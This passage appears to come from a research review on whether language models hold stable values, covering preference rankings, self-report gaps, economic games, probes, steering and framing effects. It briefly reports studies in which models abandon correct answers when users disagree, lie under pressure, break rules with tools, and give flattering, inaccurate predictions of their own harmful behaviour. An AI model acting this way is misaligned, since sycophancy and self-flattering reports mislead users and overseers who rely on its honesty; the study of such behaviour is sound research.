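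The advice is not very strong evidence, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

The link between preferences and behavior nearly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured performance. They told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they ran too few of these to detect a small one. They suggest that helpfulness training may stop preferences from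 influencing performance, or that the preferences may be shallow associations unlikely to affect it.

Zhou and Ackerman have good evidence that the rankings they measured do not work as incentives for these seven models. The post also proposes assuming that models lack desires until there is evidence otherwise. Tests of effort alone do not support so broad a conclusion. A ranking that predicts what a model advises, how it divides money and what it refuses explains several kinds of choice, so it could be a value of limited scope.

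### Choosing a task and doing it

Another commenter cited a study that seemed to contradict the post. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, all now old, rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, from planning a holiday to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks. When a model chose the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average, on a scale of about 100 points.

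The researchers prompted the models to choose a task and do it, but stopped each response as soon as the model had chosen. The result therefore shows that two kinds of stated preference agree, but not that either one affects the work.

Nahum and colleagues had the models carry out the tasks in separate sessions, and the motivation the models reported correlated with the quality of the results at 0.33 to 0.41. Motivation could explain this correlation, but a model may also give a low rating to a task it expects to do badly. Counting to a billion, for example, is both tedious and impossible to finish in one reply. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* makes a similar point about the study. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of success.

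In a further experiment, Nahum and colleagues also kept the tasks the same but added a sentence to the prompt. The results resembled those of the writing competition. Promising a $1,000 reward did not reliably improve performance across models. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference did reduce performance, but that sentence also included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction.

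### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

A model that ranks truthfulness above privacy in the abstract may still lie to protect someone's privacy in a particular story. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this discrepancy comes from the questions. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, which gave each model's stated ranking. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and the values behind the chosen actions gave a second ranking.

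The agreement between the two rankings depended on which answers the researchers allowed. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers ignored those answers. The correlation rose for other models too. The forced answers had evidently mixed firm priorities with arbitrary ones, so the measurement method caused part of the gap between the rankings.

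When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This could mean that they had no settled priorities in these cases, but the method would produce low correlations anyway once few definite answers remained. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model gives a neutral answer to 90% of them, only 12 are left to rank all 16 values. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to the question of whether honesty matters more than privacy.

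Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently so for the Claude models. Repeating the ranking should have done no harm if it were a good summary of what guided those choices. The ranking of abstract values therefore seems to leave out much of what determines a model's choice in a concrete case, and a better questionnaire might reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it.

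### What models report about themselves

Many questionnaires ask a model to describe itself, which requires it to know how it behaves. Juan Manuel Contreras tested in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* whether models describe themselves more accurately when the questions are designed for language models. The 300 items covered habits such as refusing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and its scores on five tendencies, including caution and verbosity, were stable.

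Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings of the 25 models correlated on average at 0.51 with the language-model judges' ratings, but at only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Noise in the people's ratings doesn't explain the low figure, since accurate self-descriptions could still have reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40. For caution, the tendency people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

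Two kinds of observer largely agreed about the tendencies, so these results don't suggest that the tendencies are missing. It is harder to tell whether the models lacked self-knowledge or the questionnaire was poor. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models ranked in a completely different order, so the questionnaire was probably at least part of the problem.

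In the same study, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with the user, had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. The difference was barely significant, in a single test, but it suggests that language models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. A researcher who used only language-model judges could have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate.

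Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide the clearest evidence of poor self-knowledge. They measured how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine evaluations, on topics such as lying under pressure, discrimination and breaking rules while using tools. They also asked each model to predict its own behaviour. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and compared the rates across academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject.

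When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. When they saw the exact questions, it rose to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on those questions, the predictions matched the models' own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The predictions seemed to reflect something about how AI systems tend to behave, but very little about how the models differed from one another.

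In the evaluations of rule-breaking with tools, up to about 97% of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to the individual model. The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

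Poor self-knowledge is a serious problem when a model has to describe itself, as with items such as "I tend to add disclaimers", but much less of one when it has to make a choice. A model can choose a recession over an asteroid impact without knowing anything about itself, just as a dog can prefer one food to another without being able to predict its own behaviour.

### Preferences that carry over between games

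Economic games come closer to conduct than questionnaires do, because a player can give up its own earnings to help someone else. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three open-weight models play three such games against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one game, players paid into a common fund. In another, they paid to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The researchers described a player's preferences with the formula

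U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the player's money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v measure how much the player cares about money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner.

Suppose a player cares only about money, so that q and v are zero, and each token it contributes returns 0.6 tokens to each side. Contributing 10 tokens costs the player 4 and gives the partner 6. This raises U if 6a is greater than 4(1 − a), that is, if a is above 0.4. A player with a = 0.5 should therefore contribute, while one with a = 0.2 should not.

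A model's choices don't depend only on its preferences, so Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead it planned, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random. Without these estimates, poor planning could be mistaken for selfishness. They separately estimated the same preferences from ten established tests and five of their own, in which the models made choices such as how to divide money between themselves and another person.

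Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games. But a description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its choices in the others. The games had different rules and best strategies, so this is evidence against the view that models construct every answer from scratch.

The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models mostly played characters whose priorities the researchers had specified, such as concern for the environment. Consistency across games may show only that a model applies the same instruction in each. But the tests did not reliably predict play in the games, even though the character's instructions were the same in both. A mismatch between two tasks can therefore arise even when a model has the same stated priorities in each, so it is weak evidence that the model has no priorities.

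### When ratings, choices and free text support one claim

Many of these disputes come from treating different kinds of answer as measures of the same thing. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GLM-4.7 rated five responses to someone's difficult situation and scored one about support and financial advice highest. When it compared the responses in pairs, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three results would hide these differences.

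STONIC keeps these results apart until the data justify a link between them. Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations from four collections and tested 35 model configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. To link ratings with choices, they gave a configuration 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other and half a point when the ratings were tied. They then averaged the points within each collection, subtracted 0.5, which is the score expected by chance, and gave the four collections equal weight. They reported a link only if it met all of these conditions:

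- In every collection, at least 80% of the answers were usable and they covered at least 80 situations.
- The overall effect was statistically significant after a correction for testing many configurations.
- The effect was positive in at least three of the four collections.
- Leaving out any one collection did not reverse the effect.

The researchers also had to present the choices in both orders and count answers they could not interpret as missing rather than neutral. These rules keep one large collection from dominating the result and a failure to follow the answer format from being mistaken for a lack of values.

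Seventeen configurations gave enough usable data to estimate the link between ratings and choices, and ten met every condition. The median effect among the 17 was 0.228, meaning the median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

No configuration met the conditions for a link between ratings and free text. Chetvergov and colleagues used other programs to identify the values in each written answer, and these programs gave conflicting results. The main one detected no values in almost half of the answers, while the others detected some in about 97%. The estimated links were all positive but small. Under STONIC's rule, these results leave the link unmeasured and do not show that it is absent.

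The models were much more consistent in preferring their own writing. All 17 configurations with enough data chose their own earlier answer over the prepared responses, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. They often did so when the values identified in that answer differed from those in their ratings and choices, so this consistency may come more from a familiar style than from a value.

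A similar doubt applies to the ten configurations that passed. They rated and chose among the same prepared responses, so a preference for cautious wording, for example, could have met STONIC's conditions as easily as a value could.

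## Whether an internal state drives the choices

A habit such as favouring cautious wording can affect all of a model's outputs, including its ratings, choices and essays. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for a state that represents how good each option is before the model answers. They can then alter that state and see whether the choice changes.

### Activations, probes and steering

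A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. In Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, each list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total, here called the reading, predicts something they have measured separately, such as how much the model prefers a task.

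Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The reading is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3, which equals 0.6. The weights also define a direction, and if we add them to the activations, we get 2.5, 0 and 3.2, and the reading rises to 1.89. Researchers call this steering when they do it inside a running model.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The activations might reveal how many commas a question has, for example, even if that number doesn't affect the answer. Steering is a better test of whether the model uses the information. A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also try equally strong pushes in random directions.

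### Finding a preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin (2026) looked for an internal state that drives models' choices between tasks. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had the model choose which one to do. They then fitted a utility for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

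They then showed the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the end of the user's message. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities, adjusted it on another 1,000 and tested it on a further 1,000. On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

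A probe could do well by recognising a task's topic, because a model's preference for coding will tend to extend to any coding task. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's content as numbers. This second probe did worse than the first for both models, and the gap widened on new topics.

Tests that change the preference and keep the task the same are more convincing. Adding "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt changed the models' choices about cheese tasks, and the changes in the probe's readings correlated with the changes in choices at about 0.95. In a harder version, the prompt combined a love of cheese with a dislike of maths, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify how to weigh the two, but the correlation was still 0.88. When the researchers changed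 one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character found a subject dull instead of fascinating, the probe identified the matching task among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the model uses this information, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. They changed the activations by at most 6% of their typical size. At that strength, Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when the change favoured it and about 1% of the time when the change favoured the other task. This worked even when one task was harmful and the other was not. Random directions had no effect. The researchers settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that could hardly have produced a difference of 98 percentage points.

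The same method had little effect on Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing was 6 points at a similar strength, and much stronger steering never produced a swing of more than 17 points. The probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but a preference vector has to change choices as well as predict them, so the evidence for one is much stronger in Gemma. Only some of Qwen's parts process each word, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction, but the trial was too small to show whether this was the reason.

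Even in Gemma, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers deleted the vector's direction from the activations, probably because the information needed for choosing is spread over several directions. Several other directions did predict the utilities of tasks on familiar topics, but only the original one worked well on new topics. The steering result therefore shows that this state can control a choice, but not how much it contributes without steering.

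Another experiment located part of the process that turns a model's evaluation of two tasks into an answer. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. In one set of prompts, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, copying still reversed about 31% of the choices. So just before the model answers, its activations contain information about both which task it prefers and which position to pick. Someone reading the activations at that point could confuse a preference for a task with a preference for the second option.

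### One mechanism in several characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested how the readings change when the model plays a persona. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply carrying out each task and took a reading at the end of the reply. With no persona in the prompt, Gemma's readings averaged 4.52 lower for the harmful tasks. With a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty, they averaged 1.15 higher. The text-encoder baseline still scored the harmful tasks 1.01 lower, so the persona's description in the text does not easily explain the reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap only shrank.

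The researchers then compared seven personas in Gemma: the Assistant, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. If a probe trained on the Assistant only picked up the Assistant's preferences, it should predict another persona's choices no better than the Assistant's utilities do. The Assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's preferences at −0.146, whereas the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.243, which is weak but has the right sign. Probes predicted better than the training persona's utilities in all 42 combinations of one persona for training and another for testing. Steering with the Assistant's vector also changed the choices of the other six personas, from about 5% to about 95% on average.

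This suggests that the personas share a mechanism for evaluating options, and that the persona determines which options the mechanism rates highly. If the network had fixed values and were only acting the evil part, we would expect harmful tasks to keep their low readings even when the character asked for them. It would also be hard to explain a direction that predicts choices on new topics, follows changes in preference and controls which task the model picks if the network did not evaluate options at all.

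Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever persona the model plays. They trained a probe on one persona, applied it to another, and removed the part of its predictions that either persona's preferences could explain. They then compared what was left with the preferences of the remaining personas. The remainder most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant's came second, about level with Aura's and the strategist's, so the Assistant's preferences did not seem to underlie the others' in any special way. This comparison could have missed a hidden set of preferences unlike any of the seven personas'.

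The sharing may also be limited to personas that a prompt creates. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. We can't tell whether the correlations are this low because of the fine-tuning or because Qwen shares less between its characters than Gemma does.

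None of this rules out the strongest version of the no-values account. A model that builds each answer from whatever reasons the prompt brings up could still combine them into an overall evaluation that a probe could read. For representationalists, who require an internal state that steers choices, the preference vector is a promising candidate. But a value also has to persist, and an evaluation that the model computes from scratch for each prompt might not come out the same the next time.

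### Characters that form early

A change of persona can alter the readings, so it would help to measure the persona separately. Researchers do this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined when these directions form for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). At 17 points in the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as one with the opposite trait, and computed the difference between the average activations.

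Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humor remained weak. When the researchers added early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model, its replies still showed more of the trait. The vectors had changed considerably by then, and those from the earliest checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction. The result fits the persona selection model, on which post-training selects a character that the network can already simulate, but it does not show that the chat model changes character when someone rewords a question.

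### What reframing does inside a model

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on FRAGILE, a benchmark of about 24,000 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. They rewrote each dilemma to emphasise different values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to describe one option more vividly. The overall flip rates were 28.6% for Llama 3.1, 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen 2.5. They also measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed the answers. The table gives the range across the three models.

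| Change to the dilemma | Flip rate when reframed | Flip rate when paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Stresses short-term or long-term consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Describes an option more vividly | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Vivid wording flipped no more answers than paraphrasing did. The other two rates are high partly because the researchers designed each frame to favour the option the model had rejected. Some rewrites also come close to giving a reason. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and someone deciding whether to remove the post might fairly treat these as different descriptions.

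Hwang and colleagues then examined the models' activations at the point where they give their answer, using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Internal support for the two options shifted towards the one that the frame favoured, and the cases where the answer flipped separated from the others mainly in the later layers. Frames about time brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly". Value frames brought up mostly meaningless fragments, and vivid wording brought up words including "tie", so the link between the frame and the internal state is clear only for time.

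We can't infer from these shifts whether the models evaluated the options differently. When a model answers, the activations in its last layers almost directly encode the answer, so they have to change when the answer changes, even if the model has only become more biased towards the label B.

The researchers also reduced the flips by telling the models to rely on their core values, adding a direction taken from each model's description of those values, and deleting the directions that changed most with time and vividness. Flip rates fell to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. If frames obscure a stable preference, removing their influence should lower the flip rate, but so should any intervention that makes a model lean steadily towards one option. The lower rates alone therefore do not show that the steadier answers express the model's preferences.

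### Probes across matched wordings

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) used a design closer to what we need. The researchers wrote 653 messages about mild distress, each in a basic version and five reframed ones, and gave them to seven small models. One basic message was about "feeling emotionally unsettled lately", and its documentation version read like a clinical note about a patient. The researchers labelled each reply by whether it offered restrained support or read more into the message than the user had said. The share of Gemma-9B's replies that read more into the message rose from 35% with the basic wording to 96% with the clinical-note wording.

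Probes trained on all the framings but one predicted the label from the activations in the remaining framing with a balanced accuracy between 0.73 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But a simple program that counted words and word pairs in the prompts scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The comparison may put the probes at a disadvantage, because the word counter does not seem to have been tested on an unseen framing. Still, much of what the probes detected could have been vocabulary.

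The probes also read the activations at the last word of the model's reply, so they may simply be picking up the reply's style. Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure how a model is replying rather than which outcome it prefers. Steering gives somewhat better evidence of causation, since moderate steering made several models more restrained, but stronger steering partly undid the effect in some.

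A model can at least represent a question's framing and its verdict along separate internal directions. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three small models whether actions were acceptable, sometimes mentioning a social rule and sometimes the consequences. One direction distinguished the two kinds of question, and another distinguished actions labelled acceptable in the source datasets from those labelled unacceptable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, readings along the two directions had a correlation of only 0.03. Steering along the first direction still changed the models' verdicts, so a question's wording could affect the answer through an internal state that is not itself a verdict.

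Shi's evidence is weaker for new wordings. The probe correctly identified the kind of question for 19 of 32 newly written questions, while a hand-made list of keywords got 24 right. The verdict labels also came from the datasets, so the verdict direction may represent what people generally consider acceptable rather than what the model would choose.

### A position that some requests leave unused

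In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) come closest to finding a measurement that stays constant while the outputs change. They gave six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. To find each model's own side, they made it choose between two positions six times per question, with each position listed first half the time. The choices split evenly in only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question. A model that always picked the first position would have split evenly every time, so order alone cannot explain most of the choices.

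In new conversations, the researchers asked the models to argue for an assigned side, to help a user think through a question someone had asked the user, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally. When assigned a side, all six models argued almost as strongly for one as for the other. When they gave advice on public policy, some followed the user's opinion, Grok 4.6 often argued for its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly reached no verdict.

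Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on the three open-weight models to tell whether the position in the prompt matched the model's own side. A probe trained on one kind of request also worked on the other two. Ministral 14B followed the user's opinion on policy almost completely, yet a probe could identify the side the model had chosen for itself with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.53 for the baseline.

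The researchers then steered against each model's own side. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour that side, Qwen3.8-27B's average on the user's hypothetical questions fell from 1.29 to −1.76. The same steering hardly affected the models when they were arguing for an assigned side. The model's position seems to be present during both kinds of request but to influence only the answers to hypothetical questions. As in Gemma, deleting the direction changed nothing.

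A model can therefore have a stable position even when its outputs are very different. But a request to argue for student debt relief is a good reason to do so, whatever one's own view, so the differences between these outputs are not framing instability. The researchers used only one prompt template for each kind of request, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the results would hold if the prompts were reworded. A text-encoder baseline like the one for Gemma would help rule out that the probe detects a feature of the positions themselves, such as how moderate they are.

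### Reading the preference while only the wording changes

None of these experiments measures a preference vector while changing only the wording of a question. To run such a test, researchers would first find questions on which a model's answer changes more often between two wordings than between repeats of the same wording. They would then train a probe on the model's choices in other questions and compare the probe's readings for the two options under each wording.

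Suppose the options are reporting a colleague and keeping quiet, and the gap is the reading for reporting minus the reading for keeping quiet.

| Gap, first wording | Gap, second wording | Model's answer | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Reverses | Measurement or hidden-preference account |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | Reverses | Construction on the spot or a change of persona |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | Stays the same | The vector does not decide this choice |
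| 0.1 | −0.1 | Reverses | Little, because the model is nearly indifferent |

If the gap stays at about 0.8 while the answer reverses, the model has evaluated the options the same way both times, and something between the evaluation and the answer has changed the result, possibly a response bias or random noise. The hidden-preference account also allows some noise in the evaluation itself, so the gap might vary a little between wordings, but its average over many wordings should not depend on the frame.

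If the gap reverses along with the answer, the wording has changed the evaluation. Persona vectors could help show how. If the readings for traits such as sycophancy also move, it becomes more likely that the model has changed character. If the model stays close to its usual Assistant character and only its evaluation of this question moves, the better explanation is that it constructs the evaluation on the spot. Existing persona vectors cover only a few traits, so they might miss a change from one political outlook to another.

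The readings depend on where in the text researchers take them. These models process text from left to right, so the activations for a word cannot depend on anything that comes later. If the reworded part came after the options, the readings at the options would be the same for every wording, whatever the model preferred. If researchers took the reading just before the answer, it might include the position of the option the model was about to pick. They could avoid both problems by showing one option at a time after the reworded text and collecting the choices separately. Gilg and colleagues similarly showed single tasks after a persona prompt.

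A constant reading could also come from an insensitive probe. To test this, researchers could add a fact that ought to matter, such as the colleague having already confessed, and check that the gap changes. They should also steer with the vector under both wordings. If steering controls the choice under one wording but not the other, the vector may be irrelevant in the cases where the answer flips.

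The probe's errors limit what researchers can learn from a single question. A correlation of 0.867 leaves an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.867²), or about half that of the utilities. If the errors for two options are independent, the error in the gap between their utilities has a standard deviation about 0.7 times that of the utilities. The probe would then misrank two options that really differ by half a standard deviation about 24% of the time. This is a serious limitation because flips are most common between close options. It should be easier to measure how much the gap changes between two wordings than to measure the gap itself, because the probe probably makes much the same error about an option each time. Researchers could also average the changes over many questions.

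### Whether probes can settle anything without behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of this kind are "too fragile" to identify mental states unless researchers also test behaviour in many contexts. They point out that a probe can succeed by tracking something that only correlates with its target. For example, one early probe for whether a model takes a statement to be true worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones.

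Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can separate states that have similar effects. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. We tell acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances, since acceptance depends on the practical stakes and belief should depend on the evidence. Similarly, a high probe reading for helping a user might mean that the model prefers to help, or only that it treats helping as what the conversation calls for. Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether it has desires.

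This objection is strong against training a probe on one set of prompts and concluding that a model has values. It is weaker against the proposed test, which compares readings with choices under each wording and uses steering to check that the state affects behaviour. The preference vector comes from thousands of choices, and Gilg and colleagues tested it on new topics and several characters. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes that, for moral probes, disagreement between a model's internal readings should predict inconsistency in its behaviour. If a probe failed this test, we would have no reason to trust its readings when the wording changes.

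Unstable answers alone can hardly distinguish a noisy preference from no preference. Internal measurements are useful because different accounts of the instability can fit the same answers but differ on what happens to the model's underlying evaluation. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, and deny only that they can provide all or most of the explanation.

Their warning about context still applies to any result from the test. A vector that Gemma uses to choose between a maths problem and a short story may play no part when it works as an agent with access to someone's email. Even within a single setting, the test may not explain a model's choices. Qwen's probe correlated more strongly with its choices than Gemma's did, but pushing along the same direction hardly changed them, so a constant reading in Qwen would be weak evidence about why its answer flipped.

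## A study that would separate the accounts

A study needs several measurements for which the four accounts predict different results, because neither an internal reading nor a flip rate is enough by itself to explain a reversed answer. Four imaginary respondents that work in different ways but have the same flip rate help to show which measurements are needed.

### Four respondents with one flip rate

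Each respondent answers yes-or-no questions. Every question has two wordings, one that leans towards "yes" and one that leans towards "no", and each wording starts a new conversation.

- The noisy respondent has a fixed preference on every question and expresses it correctly 80% of the time, with a fresh random error each time.
- The split respondent plays one of two characters who disagree about every question. Each character is perfectly consistent. One appears in 80% of conversations and the other in 20%, whatever the wording.
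- The biased respondent has a fixed stance on every question. On 68% of questions the stance is stronger than the pull of the wording. On the other 32% the wording wins.
- The empty respondent has no views. Any new wording has an 80% chance of getting a "yes", whatever the question is about, and the same wording always gets the same answer.

The biased respondent flips on exactly the 32% of questions where its stance is too weak. For the other three, the chance that two answers disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%.

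To compare them further, we assume that the noisy respondent truly prefers "yes" on half of the questions and "no" on the other half, and that the split respondent's characters and the biased respondent's stances are balanced in the same way. We also assume that no respondent's earlier answers affect its later ones.

If researchers repeat one wording in a new conversation, the noisy respondent may make a different error and the split respondent may play a different character, so both still flip 32% of the time. The biased and empty respondents never flip in this test. If both wordings appear in one conversation, the split respondent stops flipping, because one character answers both.

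The last test splits 100 wordings of each question into two halves of 50, each with equal numbers leaning toward "yes" and "no". The score for a question is the share of "yes" answers in one half, and the researchers correlate the two halves' scores across questions. The noisy respondent's scores are close to 80% or 20%, which gives a variance of 0.3², or 0.09, between questions. Chance adds 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032, so the correlation is 0.09/0.0932, or 0.97. The split respondent's correlation is the same. The biased respondent scores 100%, 50% or 0% on each question and gets the same score in both halves, so its correlation is 1. The empty respondent's scores differ only by chance, so its correlation is about 0.

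| Respondent | Flips between wordings | Flips when one wording is repeated | Flips between wordings in one conversation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0.97 |
| Split | 32% | 32% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Biased | 32% | 0% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Empty | 32% | 0% | 32% | About 0 |

The balance between true "yes" and true "no" answers matters because if the noisy respondent preferred "yes" on every question, all its scores would be about 80%, and the correlation between halves would fall to zero, like the empty respondent's.

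The assumption of fresh errors matters too, because if each wording disturbed the noisy respondent's preference in the same way every time, repeating a wording would never produce a flip. Its results would then be almost the same as the biased respondent's. Researchers would have to look at where the flips occur, since the biased respondent always flips on the same questions and in the direction of the pull, while the noisy respondent could flip on any question.

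### Looking at combinations of answers

Psychologists have a similar problem with people whose choices vary. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, showed that percentages can hide whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose someone compares three gambles on 100 occasions and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time each. This person may have been consistent on every occasion, ranking the gambles A, B, C on 33 of them, C, A, B on 33 and B, C, A on 34. Or they may have chosen in a circle every time, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A on 66 occasions and the reverse on 34. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by looking at the combination of choices on each occasion.

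Birnbaum solves this by asking each question twice in a session, with other questions in between, and treating reversals as errors. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends this approach to people whose true preferences change between sessions. If answers reverse more often between sessions than within them, the excess indicates a change of preference.

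For a language model, a conversation can take the place of a session. But the method assumes that errors are independent, and a model can read its earlier answer and repeat it. Earlier messages also change answers in other ways. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that 44.7% of answers differed materially from those given to the same final message without the earlier conversation. Many of the changed answers were better because the earlier messages contained useful information. A study should therefore also copy conversation openings and ask one question in each copy.

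### What the study would contain

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model values honesty. They write 100 questions in which honesty conflicts with kindness, loyalty or profit, and make "yes" the honest answer to half of them to control for response bias. They put every question in 20 wordings and four formats: yes or no, labelled options, ratings and free text. They ask each version five times in new conversations. This takes 40,000 answers per model, fewer than the average of about 59,000 Huang collected per configuration.

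The study must ask every question in every wording and format, because otherwise a feature of the format can look like a value. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two reasonable options, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. The models chose that option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour, but their ranking was more stable across the two roles than chance would produce. However, each scenario always listed its options in the same order, and the secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore have scored high in both roles and kept its rank. A pilot had found no substantial order effects, but the researchers no longer have the details needed to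 judge how sensitive it was.

Researchers can analyse such a design with generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to use the theory for ratings by language models. It divides the variation in answers into parts due to the question, the wording, particular combinations of question and wording, and repetition. For the noisy respondent, 36% of the variation comes from the question and 64% from repetition. For the empty respondent, all of it comes from combinations of question and wording. For the biased respondent, 68% comes from the question, 10% from the wording and 22% from combinations of the two.

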